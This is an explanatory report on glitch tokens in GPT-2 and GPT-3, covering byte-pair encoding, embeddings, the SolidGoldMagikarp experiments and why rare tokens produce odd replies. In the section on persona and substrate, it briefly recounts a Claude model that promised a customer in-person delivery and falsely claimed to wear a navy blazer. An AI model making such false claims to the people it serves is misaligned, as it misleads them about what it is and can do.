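# Glitch Tokens and the Gap Between a Language Model and Its Human-Like Persona

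## Tokens, embeddings and personas

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that the model cannot reliably repeat, spell or otherwise handle. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, compute how a text is likely to continue, one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a character, and the vocabulary is the list of all tokens that a model can take in or put out. Models handle most tokens without trouble. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) gave the first detailed account of some exceptions. In one test, Rumbelow and Watkins asked a version of GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI had released in 2020, to repeat the string "StreamerBot". The reply was "You're a jerk." Other runs of the same request often produced an evasive reply in which the speaker claimed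 not to know what the user was talking about.

Such a failure can be interpreted in different ways when a system's output otherwise reads like a person's. One tempting interpretation is that the failure exposed something alien beneath a polite surface. Another is that it has no human counterpart, since anyone who can read "StreamerBot" can also say it. Judging either interpretation requires some knowledge of how a language model takes in and produces text.

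### From text to tokens

A neural network does arithmetic, so a separate program called the tokenizer first has to turn text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) shows that the tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, splits the word "Tokenization" into two tokens, numbers 30,642 and 1,634. The model receives only those two numbers, not the letters, so it has to learn about the spelling of words indirectly during training.

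Around 2015, translation software that gave every word its own number typically had room for 30,000 to 50,000 words. It had no good way to handle the rest, such as rare names or the long compounds that German forms freely. Using single characters would cover every word, but it makes sequences very long, and long sequences take a lot of computation to process. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) proposed a compromise called byte-pair encoding (BPE), adapted from a 1994 data-compression method. BPE builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair of units into a new unit.

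The procedure is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the text for building a tokenizer contains only "gold" six times, "old" four times, "golf" three times and "fold" twice. The starting vocabulary is the five letters d, f, g, l and o. Counting adjacent letters shows that o comes directly before l in all fifteen words, l before d in twelve, and g before o in nine. Since o and l are the most frequent pair, they merge first, and the counting starts again with "ol" as a single unit.

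| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New unit | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | g·o·l·d, o·l·d, g·o·l·f, f·o·l·d |
| 1 | o + l | 15 | ol | g·ol·d, ol·d, g·ol·f, f·ol·d |
| 2 | ol + d | 12 | old | g·old, old, g·ol·f, f·old |
| 3 | g + old | 6 | gold | gold, old, g·ol·f, f·old |

If the process stops here, the final vocabulary has eight entries: the five starting symbols (d, f, g, l and o) and one for each merge (ol, old and gold). The number of merges is the only setting the developer has to choose. The fifteen words started as 56 letters and are now 23 tokens. "Gold" is now a single token, while "golf", which is half as common, still takes three.

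The same merges, applied in the same order, will also cut up words that were absent from the counts. "Doll" comes out as d·ol·l.

BPE adds entries to the vocabulary based on frequency alone. "Ol" means nothing in English, but it has an entry, and it keeps that entry even though "old" and "gold" now cover most of its occurrences. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that BPE always keeps the smaller pieces after a merge, which often leaves junk fragments in the vocabulary.

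### The vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes how GPT-2 runs BPE on bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of on characters. Any text in any script is a string of bytes, so a starting list of the 256 possible bytes is enough, whereas a list of all Unicode characters would have needed more than 130,000 entries. The finished vocabulary has 50,257 entries, made up of the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one special marker for the end of a document.

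Radford and colleagues also restricted merging. Plain BPE had wasted vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog." and "dog!", so they forbade merges between different kinds of character, such as letters and punctuation. They made an exception for spaces, and as a result many tokens include a leading space. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives the example "2 + 2 = 4". Under the GPT-2 vocabulary, the first 2 is token 17 and the second, which includes the space before it, is token 362. The model receives these as two different inputs and can learn that they are related only through training. The most famous glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", also begins with a space and is token 43,453.

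Small differences in spacing can still change a model's answer. In *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model given "fort awesome" described a library of icons. For "fortawesome", the tokenizer produced a glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts.

GPT-3 took over GPT-2's vocabulary. OpenAI's table lists it for GPT-3 models like the original "davinci", but lists a close relative for two later ones, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so Rumbelow and Watkins's statement that all GPT-3 models used it is slightly too broad. Newer models use different vocabularies. GPT-4's has about 100,000 entries, the GPT-5 series uses yet another one according to the *tiktoken rs* reference page for programmers on docs.rs, and the ten models that Tang and colleagues tested have vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 entries. Tokenizers can also split the same word differently.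 "Antidisestablishmentarianism" is five tokens for GPT-2 and six for GPT-4, whose tokenizer splits "establishment" in two. A glitch token is therefore specific to a model and its vocabulary, and the same string may be several unremarkable tokens elsewhere.

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, and the vocabulary then normally stays fixed. Karpathy and Turgutlu stress that these are separate stages, each with its own collection of text. The two collections may differ because nobody checked, or on purpose. For example, a developer who wants the model to handle Japanese efficiently can put more Japanese into the tokenizer's text, which produces more merges for Japanese and so shorter sequences. The model gets every entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, including entries that hardly appear in its own training text. Most of the problems with glitch tokens start with these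 rare entries.

### Embeddings, scores and temperature

A token's number identifies a row in a large table. The row holds the token's embedding, the learned list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each row has 768 numbers and the whole table has nearly 39 million. At first these numbers carry no information about the tokens, but during training, small corrections adjust them to improve the model's predictions. Tokens with related meanings tend to end up with similar embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins were studying clusters of such tokens when they came across the glitch tokens.

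From there the embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe two operations in each layer. One moves information between positions in the text, and the other combines and enriches the information at each position. In their example, "Michael Jordan plays", one layer brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Later layers combine the two and retrieve an association with basketball, and another layer carries that association to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

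The output at that last position is again a list of numbers. The model has a second set of learned lists, the unembeddings, one for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token as the next output, the model multiplies this output by the token's unembedding, entry by entry, and adds up the results. In some models, such as GPT-2, a token's embedding and unembedding are the same list, and engineers call these models "tied". Others, such as Llama 3, learn two separate lists.

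A short formula turns the scores into probabilities. If s(i) is the score of token i, then its probability is

p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) ÷ Σ exp(s(j) / T),

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the developer chooses. Take three candidate tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0 and ignore all the others. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. At 0.5 they are 88%, 12% and 0.2%. The lower the temperature, the more the leading candidate takes. At exactly 0 the formula breaks down, because it would divide by zero, and by convention the program then simply picks the token with the highest score. It adds that token to the text, and the whole calculation runs again for the next one.

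At temperature 0, the same prompt should yield the same reply every time. Rumbelow and Watkins ran their GPT-3 tests at that setting, so the change from insult to evasion between runs was itself an anomaly.

To repeat a string, a language model has to identify its tokens rather than copy the marks as a photocopier would. A token's embedding must be distinctive enough to identify it, the layers must carry that identity forward to the point where the reply begins, and the same token's unembedding must produce the highest score. This is routine for an ordinary word, but any of these steps could fail for a token that was barely trained. The model will still answer, because the decoding procedure picks a next token whether or not any candidate makes sense.

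### Base models, instruction-tuned models and chat assistants

The machinery described so far doesn't explain the tone of the reply, but distinguishing the stages of training helps explain it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, reserves the term "base model" for a model that has been through only the first stage, in which it learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum discussions continue. A base model has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Given a request to repeat a string, it might supply the string, but it might equally supply a second request or an annoyed reply from another forum member, since documents can continue in any of these ways.

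Predicting documents well requires some understanding of the people in them. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The base model continues the story by having David write a lukewarm letter, which makes sense only given what each of them wants and knows. Marks and colleagues argue more broadly that a base model learns to simulate many such characters.

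An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow requests. The GPT-3 version used in the "StreamerBot" test, davinci-instruct-beta, was an early example. Rumbelow and Watkins chose it because they assumed it would be the most capable of following such a simple instruction.

A chat assistant is a product built around a model of this kind. The software lays out the conversation as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's part. Even a base model can do this to some extent. One early method placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the most likely continuation was a reply in the same style. Developers now also train the model on such dialogues, reinforcing the replies they want. The model still predicts the next token, but training has changed which tokens score highest.

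### Persona and substrate

A persona is the consistent character that a model's text presents to a reader, such as the helpful assistant. The substrate is everything that produces that text: the tokenizer, the weights (the learned numbers, including the embeddings) and the computations. Beckmann and Butlin use "substrate" to mean the computer chips, which this report's definition excludes.

An assistant's courtesy and its apologies for mistakes are features of its persona, whereas the fact that GPT-2 receives the second 2 in "2 + 2 = 4" as token 362 concerns the substrate. Confusing the two leads to odd results. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending-machine business, promised a customer delivery "in person" and claimed to be wearing a navy blue blazer. The claim makes sense as a line from a character, but it was false, since nothing in the substrate could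 have worn a blazer.

The distinction is between two ways of describing the same machine. Researchers can partly locate a persona in a model's internal activity. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports experiments on three open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. The researchers prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as editor and jester, and asked it questions from a list of 240. They computed a direction for each role from the model's internal activity, and could then see where the default assistant lay among the roles.

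"You're a jerk" can be described in terms of the substrate or the persona. In the substrate, embedding number 37,574 went into the network, and the tokens that spell out an insult scored highest, one after another. In terms of the persona, a character was rude to the user. The first description is true whether or not the second is. The second is less certain because a persona has to be consistent, and something that insults the user on one run and merely fails to understand the question on the next may not be a character.

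## What happened when GPT models were asked to repeat these tokens

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were searching for the prompts that would make a language model most likely to produce a chosen word. The work was part of SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. Their method adjusted embeddings in small steps, so it depended on related tokens having similar embeddings. To examine this, they sorted the whole vocabulary into clusters using k-means, a standard procedure that divides points into a chosen number of groups and gives each group a centre, the average of its members.

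To see what a cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre, expecting a typical member. But the same few odd strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and most of them didn't belong to the cluster. In the model they were looking at, these tokens lay close to the average of the entire vocabulary. A Google search turned up nothing substantial, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

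### Searching the whole vocabulary

ChatGPT was poorly suited to following this up because it had no temperature setting and OpenAI seemed to be changing it daily. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore switched to davinci-instruct-beta, set the temperature to 0 and wrote twelve similar versions of the request "Please can you repeat back the string … to me?"

Rumbelow and Watkins then put all 50,257 tokens into requests of this kind and automatically compared the replies with the originals, ignoring capitals and quotation marks. The vast majority came back intact, a few of them spelled out with hyphens, but a few thousand did not. In a second pass, they put these few thousand tokens into lists of 50 and asked ChatGPT to repeat each list as accurately as it could. After they removed every token that ChatGPT reproduced, 374 remained, or about 0.7% of the vocabulary.

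They sorted the 374 into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The confused ones are often pieces of words that rarely stand alone. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics". The model had evidently identified these tokens and completed the words they came from. That is a much milder fault than turning " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute". With a little more prompting, ChatGPT would produce the fragments too.

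The groups overlap, and Rumbelow and Watkins call their own definition fuzzy. They later extended the list of weird tokens to 141, and two entries, " Leilan" and "aterasu", now appear in both published lists. The total of 374 may understate each model's failures because it counts only tokens that gave both models trouble. The second pass dropped tokens that ChatGPT repeated, even though davinci-instruct-beta had failed on them.

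### The replies

The strangest replies came from davinci-instruct-beta. Rumbelow and Watkins grouped them by type, and the following examples are all theirs.

| Type of reply | String in the request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | various | "I can't hear you." |
| Substitution | " guiIcon" | "idiosyncrasy" |
| Insult | a token for a fragment of a character | "You're a nerd." |
| Ominous humour | " externalTo" | "They're not going to be happy about this." |
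| False spelling | " strutConnector" | "C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L" |
| False pronunciation | "oreAndOnline" | "It's pronounced 'noun'" |
| Security | various | "You are not authorized to access this information." |
| Religion | " Dragonbound" | "Deity" |

Some substitutions kept part of the original string. " Skydragon" produced "Dragons" among other words, " InstoreAndOnline" produced "Institute" and "Instruction", and one reply to " TPPStreamerBot" was "TPP practition". Since " Skydragon" is a single token, "Dragons" suggests that the model had learned something about it. The replies to the other two strings are weaker evidence. The vocabulary entries for those strings have no leading space, but the published requests put one in front of them, so the tokenizer must have split each string into at least two pieces. "Inst" and "TPP" may have come from pieces the model could read and copy.

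When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute" over many attempts, though the two have no visible connection. A reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), asked the related model text-davinci-003 to list words associated with the string, and the list began "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide". That model apparently treated the token as an ordinary word about distributing things, so the error wasn't confined to repetition. The same reader got "Cryptocurrency" and "Bitcoin" for " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, so the model must have learned something about that token.

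Other replies contained the text of a different glitch token from the one in the request. When asked to repeat "龍喚士", davinci-instruct-beta could answer with "Dragonbound", although all twelve versions of the request to repeat " Dragonbound" itself produced "Deity". The output text doesn't show which tokens produced it, so the model may have written "Dragonbound" with smaller tokens, such as "Dragon" and "bound", rather than with the glitch token.

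The oddest pattern was that " newcom" kept appearing in replies about other strings. For example, a model responded to " TheNitrome" with "You can't repeat back the string ' newcom'". The string " newcom" is the beginning of "newcomer" and an ordinary token that GPT models repeat without difficulty. Rumbelow and Watkins generated many thousands of replies from 133 tokens and estimated that about 15% contained it. Three other word fragments, "slaught", "senal" and "volunte", appeared regularly but less often.

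One reader suggested that the clipped forms came from stemming, which cuts words down to a root for search indexes. That might explain why the vocabulary contains such fragments but, as another reader objected, not why requests to repeat glitch tokens would produce them. Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether " newcom" had a special position among GPT-3's embeddings, but they couldn't check because OpenAI had not published the embeddings. GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, did not show this behavior.

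### A repetition test with worked examples

GPT-2 and GPT-J almost never repeated a glitch token when Rumbelow and Watkins gave them the "please repeat" requests. This is weak evidence on its own, because both are base models, which had not been trained to follow requests. Rumbelow and Watkins also used three-shot prompting, a fairer test because the model only has to continue a pattern. They gave three examples of a string in quotation marks followed by an arrow and the same string again, using "Turntable", " expectation" (with a leading space) and "215". The fourth line had the test string and the arrow, and the model had to complete it.

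They ran it on 85 glitch tokens, then on 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Glitch tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

These are the most reliable numbers in the two posts because they include a comparison. GPT-J copied every word and every nonsense string but only a fifth of the glitch tokens, so neither the format of the test nor a general weakness at copying can explain its failures.

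The nonsense column shows that random strings were easier to repeat than glitch tokens, even though the model has almost certainly never seen those strings, while a username used as a glitch token at least exists somewhere on the web. The tokenizer has no entry for a string like "k7vq2m", so it cuts it into short pieces, mostly single letters, digits and common pairs. Each piece occurs all over the training text. That text is also full of names, codes and addresses that appear more than once, so training gives the model plenty of practice at copying familiar tokens in an unfamiliar order. A glitch token is a single entry, so if the model has a poor embedding for it, there are no familiar pieces to copy instead.

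The same string can be hard or easy for a model to repeat, depending on how the tokenizer splits it. A reader of the follow-up noticed that ChatGPT repeated "rawdownload" correctly when he left out the quotation marks. A reply in the discussion explained that "rawdownload" is a single glitch token, 30,905, when it comes directly after a quotation mark. After a space, the tokenizer splits it into two common tokens, " raw" (8,246) and "download" (15,002).

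Model size doesn't explain the results, since GPT-J is much bigger than GPT2-xl and did far worse on the glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the position of the embeddings matters, because glitch tokens lie near the average of the vocabulary in GPT2-small and GPT-J but far from it in GPT2-xl. A reader suggested instead that it matters that GPT-J has separate weights for embedding and unembedding, while the two GPT-2 models use the same weights for both. That could make repetition harder for GPT-J, but it can't explain the gap between GPT2-small and GPT2-xl. Neither post includes a test of either idea.

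### How the failures differed between models

Rumbelow and Watkins found that when the base models failed on the "please repeat" requests, the models' replies were blander than GPT-3's. Many were grovelling apologies, such as "I'm really, really, really sorry, but I'm unable to do that". GPT2-xl occasionally got stuck repeating a grandiose sentence, such as "I am the one who is the most powerful in the world". Small base models often fall into loops, and Rumbelow and Watkins report no comparison with ordinary strings here, so it is hard to know how much of this behavior the glitch tokens caused.

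When asked to repeat a glitch token, ChatGPT usually stalled, opening a quotation mark and producing nothing after it. For a handful of tokens it gave a fixed wrong answer, such as "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and "reception" for " guiActiveUn". With longer strings, it sometimes repeated the beginning and stopped where a shorter glitch token began. These responses changed as OpenAI updated the product. When Rumbelow and Watkins first tried " Smartstocks", ChatGPT answered "Followers". A couple of weeks later it answered "406", and by the time they published their post it stalled on the token.

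The sinister and insulting replies that made the story famous came mainly from davinci-instruct-beta, but press reports blurred the distinction between that model and ChatGPT. Felton (2023), in *Entering These "Unspeakable" Words Makes ChatGPT Act Strangely, Researchers Find*, wrote that the chatbot itself turned insulting, and Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* listed insults and bizarre humour among ChatGPT's responses. ChatGPT did sometimes respond with alarm. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins describe giving it web code that contained several of the tokens. They had to explain that the code held no malicious script and seemed to describe an ivory or champagne-coloured dress for sale.

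Some of these differences go back to the base model that each instruction-tuned model came from. In *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023), the pseudonymous researchers janus and jdp asked several models to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and started the answer for them with "The word is" and an opening quotation mark. text-davinci-002 gave a probability of 99.99% to "dis", the start of "disperse", as the next token, while text-davinci-003 gave 99.84% to "dist", the start of "distribute". Both models come from the base model code-davinci-002, which gave the two tokens 32.0% and 32.7%. An older base model, davinci, gave each of them less than 0.04%.

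So the misreading was already there before these models were trained to follow instructions. That training made one of two existing answers nearly certain, but a different one each time. Janus and jdp found weaker matches of the same sort between three smaller models and their bases. They found none for davinci-instruct-beta, the model with the most colourful replies. Its most likely first token, "e", had a probability of about 23%, and no base model they tried gave that token an unusually high score. They also note that instruction-tuned models responded to glitch tokens in a much more structured way than base models, whose output varied more from one sample to the next.

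### Different answers at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, davinci-instruct-beta gave varying answers to many requests that contained glitch tokens. Requests with " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors were responsible. They reasoned that if the model has no good continuation, several candidates may have almost the same score, so a tiny error can change which one the model picks. People with inside knowledge of GPT had told them that such errors were known but rare.

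Rounding errors arise because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token.

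Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of additions can change between two identical requests to commercial services in general. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch depends on how busy it is. The software chooses the order of its additions partly according to the batch size, so other people's traffic can alter the last digits of a calculation. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the engineers forced the additions into a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were the same.

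An ordinary question about a physicist can thus vary at temperature 0 as well. Rumbelow and Watkins's guess adds a near-tie between the most likely next tokens, and later experiments on other models support that part. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of the same question diverging at a choice between "know" and "have". "Know" led by 49.8% to 43.9% in one run, while "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point in the other.

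Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured where such reversals happen. They had a small open model make the same 32,640 predictions twice, first running one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, and in all of them the two leading scores had been less than 0.05 apart. If those two tokens were the only candidates, their probabilities would be no further apart than about 51% and 49%. None of the 31,235 predictions with a larger gap changed. Rerunning the sequences one at a time changed nothing, so the batching caused the reversals. However, the size of the numerical errors depends on the number format, and less precise formats can reverse larger gaps.

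Nobody has published the same measurement for glitch tokens in davinci-instruct-beta, but the probabilities from janus and jdp allow a partial check. code-davinci-002 gave "dis" and "dist" probabilities of 32.0% and 32.7%, which correspond to scores only 0.02 apart, well inside the range where Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw reversals. This near-tie comes from one glitch token in one model. Given the same prompt, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave almost all the probability to wrong answers, so a glitch token doesn't always produce a near-tie.

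A near-tie would also explain how a tiny error can turn an insult into an evasion. "You're a jerk" and "I don't know what you're talking about" differ from the first word. If "You" and "I" have almost equal scores, rounding determines which one the model outputs, and every later token depends on that choice. The two replies to " guiActiveUn" share the words "You are" and differ at the next word, which is "not" in one and "a" in the other. If this explanation is right, the model's attitude to the user does not change between runs.

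### The limits of the evidence, and the patch

The examples in the two posts are a selection of the most striking replies. Rumbelow and Watkins published fuller records for the first 73 tokens they found, but apart from the rough 15% for " newcom" they give no overall rates for the types of reply. Readers can't tell from the posts how common insults were among the failures. Rumbelow and Watkins rarely generated more than 15 replies to any one prompt, and they note that switching between single and double quotation marks often changed the answer completely. Other wordings might have produced quite different replies.

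There was also no control for the content of the strange replies. The search showed that davinci-instruct-beta could repeat most tokens, but not what its replies looked like when it failed for other reasons. An informal experiment in the comments on the follow-up suggests that this matters. A reader gave text-davinci-003 a list of glitch tokens, called it a coded language and asked how its inventor might describe itself. The answer began "I am a powerful being". When another reader suggested a control, he sent the same request without the glitch tokens. That answer began "I am a sentient being", so the wording of the request was enough to produce a grand self-description.

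Most of this work also involved models that outsiders could use only through OpenAI's website and programming interface. Rumbelow and Watkins could inspect the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, which behaved less strikingly, but not those of the GPT-3 models that gave the memorable replies. Soon after they published their findings, Rumbelow noticed that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT overnight. In an update to their first post on 14 February 2023, they confirmed that the old requests no longer had the same effect on ChatGPT, but they could not see what OpenAI had altered. The GPT-3 models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models directly, were still giving strange replies then, especially davinci-instruct-beta.

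## How a string gets a token that the model hardly learns

To explain a glitch token, we have to say why the string was frequent enough for BPE to give it a token, and why the model then hardly learned it.

### Where the strings came from

Readers of Rumbelow and Watkins's first post soon recognised " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the username of a Reddit regular on r/counting, where members count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of these comments. Five other counters have tokens: " TheNitromeFan", " RandomRedditorWithNo", " Smartstocks", " Adinida" and " davidjl". The last is probably davidjl123, who had 163,477 posts there according to Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. The token lacks the digits because GPT-2's rules forbid merging letters with digits. GPT-4 also had a token for "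 davidjl", which it read as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

Other strings come from the code behind online shops ("quickShip", "inventoryQuantity", "BuyableInstoreAndOnline") and from files that computer games write. Ten come from Kerbal Space Program, a rocket-building game, and several more come from Minecraft and Rocket League logs. Others, including " Leilan" and " Skydragon", come from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. This group also includes "サーティワン", Japanese for "thirty-one". The game once ran a dungeon sponsored by the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, with puns on its 31 flavours.

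Software produced much of this text, and software repeats the same strings far more than people do. The clearest case is "ÃÂ", which appears when a program decodes special characters wrongly. GPT-2 has separate tokens for one, two and four copies in a row, and so on up to a token of 64 characters. *A new class of glitch tokens* reports a search for the longest one in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. All 9,468 occurrences came from archive.org, where one page repeated "ÃÂ" for 200,000 characters. BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from, so a few corrupted pages can give a string its own token.

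### What the token numbers record

GPT-2's vocabulary lists the 256 bytes first, then the merges in the order BPE made them. A token's number therefore shows roughly how frequent it was, and consecutive numbers indicate consecutive merges. For example, " RandomRedditor" is token 36,173 and " RandomRedditorWithNo" is 36,174.

Suppose the full username occurs 500 times and " RandomRedditor" is always followed by "WithNo". When BPE merges the pieces of " RandomRedditor", the new token has a count of 500. The pair " RandomRedditor" and "WithNo" also has a count of 500, so BPE merges it next, which is why the two tokens are neighbours. This second merge replaces every occurrence of the shorter token with the longer one. The shorter token stays in the vocabulary, but no remaining text produces it.

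Rumbelow and Watkins found more than a dozen such nested families. " TheNitrome" (42,089) comes just before " TheNitromeFan" (42,090), and "reportprint" (30,897) just before "embedreportprint" (30,898). "StreamerBot", which got the reply "You're a jerk", is a piece of "TPPStreamerBot", a bot that reposted messages from the operator of Twitch Plays Pokémon, an event in which thousands of viewers played one game together. The shop string "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" left behind "oreAndOnline". *A new class of glitch tokens* points out that a model would never see this shorter token if it occurs only inside the longer string.

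A wide gap between two token numbers means that the shorter string also occurred outside the longer one. "GoldMagikarp" is token 42,202, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" came 1,251 merges later. The likely reason is Reddit's page layout, which prints a username both on its own and after "u/", where no space comes before it. "GoldMagikarp" is counted in both forms, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" is counted only where a space comes before the name. *A new class of glitch tokens* mentions this layout but also suggests that BPE had at first read too few of this user's posts to build the whole name. The order of the posts can't matter, because BPE counts all its text before each merge.

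Ordinary words leave fragments too. " practition" is token 17,629, and " practitioners" and " practitioner" came later, at 24,068 and 32,110. Once they existed, the tokenizer rarely used the fragment. A search of OpenWebText found 13 examples, mostly misspellings, words broken across lines and the rare verb "practitioning". In the discussion thread *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, the researcher who ran the search estimated that some fragments start to glitch when they occur fewer than about 15 times. Only a minority of the fragments on the list glitched, including " practition" and "ortunately".

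Leftover fragments explain many glitch tokens, even if the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same text. They can't explain " TheNitromeFan" or " SolidGoldMagikarp", because these are the longest tokens in their families, and text that contains those names would still produce them.

### Filtered out, or only rare?

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI built the tokenizer from raw web text and then trained the models on more carefully selected text. Forum threads full of numbers and logs full of variable names would be obvious things to leave out. Greg Maxwell, the Bitcoin developer behind " gmaxwell", wondered in the comments whether someone at OpenAI had removed text about him and Peter Todd, whose username is also a glitch token, after an early model began to defame them. Both had been targets of online abuse.

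Radford and colleagues describe only one collection of text for GPT-2, which is a problem for both versions. If OpenAI built the tokenizer from that same collection, nothing was filtered out between building the tokenizer and training the model. A separate collection may have existed, but nobody outside OpenAI has found evidence of one.

*Glitch token catalog*, by the same researcher as *A new class of glitch tokens*, took a more direct approach, running GPT-2's tokenizer over all 20,610 files of OpenWebText and counting how many files contained each token. Most of the known glitch tokens were rare, and most of the rare tokens the researcher tested turned out to glitch.

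| Token | Files containing it | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| "EStreamFrame" | 0 | a software library for the game service Steam |
| "?????-?????-" | 0 | unknown |
| "EngineDebug" | 3 | error logs from a game |
| "catentry" | 4 | shop inventories |
| "UCHIJ" | 5 | Minecraft crash logs |
| " practition" | 13 | misspellings and broken lines |
| "TextColor" | 97 | program code |
| "ーン" | 635 | Japanese spellings of English words |
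| ".[" | 20,604 | references, mostly in Wikipedia |

The researcher found a source for nearly every string and concluded that most of them had probably not been excluded from training. *A new class of glitch tokens* leaves the argument for this to a later post, so for now the only evidence is the counts of how often the strings occur. The counts do show that a token can glitch even if it appears in the training data. "UCHIJ" occurs 880 times across five files, always as the start of "UCHIJAAAA", so a model could learn little about it beyond what follows it.

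But OpenWebText is a reconstruction, so a count of zero or five there may not match the count in the original. These counts are also weak evidence about GPT-3, which produced the famous replies. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a much larger and different collection while keeping GPT-2's vocabulary. That change in training data alone could make a token rare, even if no one deliberately removed anything.

Land and Bartolo looked for tokens that a model gives less than a 1% probability even when the prompt strongly invites it to repeat them. They confirmed 67 in GPT2-xl, but 200 in GPT-J, whose developers had reused GPT-2's tokenizer and trained the model on their own text. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J and in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with the same tokenizer, but not in GPT-2. GPT-2 had apparently seen enough of the name to pass this test.

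A second comparison is even closer, because the two models have nearly identical vocabularies. The developers of GPT-NeoX, another open model, built its tokenizer from the same text they trained the model on, and Land and Bartolo confirmed just 10 under-trained tokens there. OLMo, a later model, reused that tokenizer but was trained on different text, and the number rose to 178. The models differ in other ways too, but the main cause seems to be a mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's training text, which can arise just from reusing a tokenizer.

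GPT-2's own processing probably removed tabs and carriage returns too. Land and Bartolo found that these characters look untrained in GPT-2, although they are common in raw text, and suspect that a clean-up step removed them before training. They have tokens because GPT-2's vocabulary includes every byte, so we can't infer anything about the tokenizer's text from their presence in the vocabulary.

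Two of ChatGPT's wrong answers were numbers, "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and "406" for " Smartstocks", and the text around a name on r/counting is mostly numbers. A reader who noticed this suggested that the model had learned to treat the names as numbers. If so, the tokens can't have been entirely absent from the training data, since the model would have had no surrounding text to learn from. A string that is common in one unusual setting may still be very rare everywhere else.

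The clue is suggestive but rests on only two cases. ChatGPT had earlier read " Smartstocks" as "Followers" and " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of another counter, as "distribute". *A new class of glitch tokens* also reports a failed attempt to make GPT-2 count by prompting it with counters' names. GPT-2 continued as if the names came from Reddit, but in ordinary sentences.

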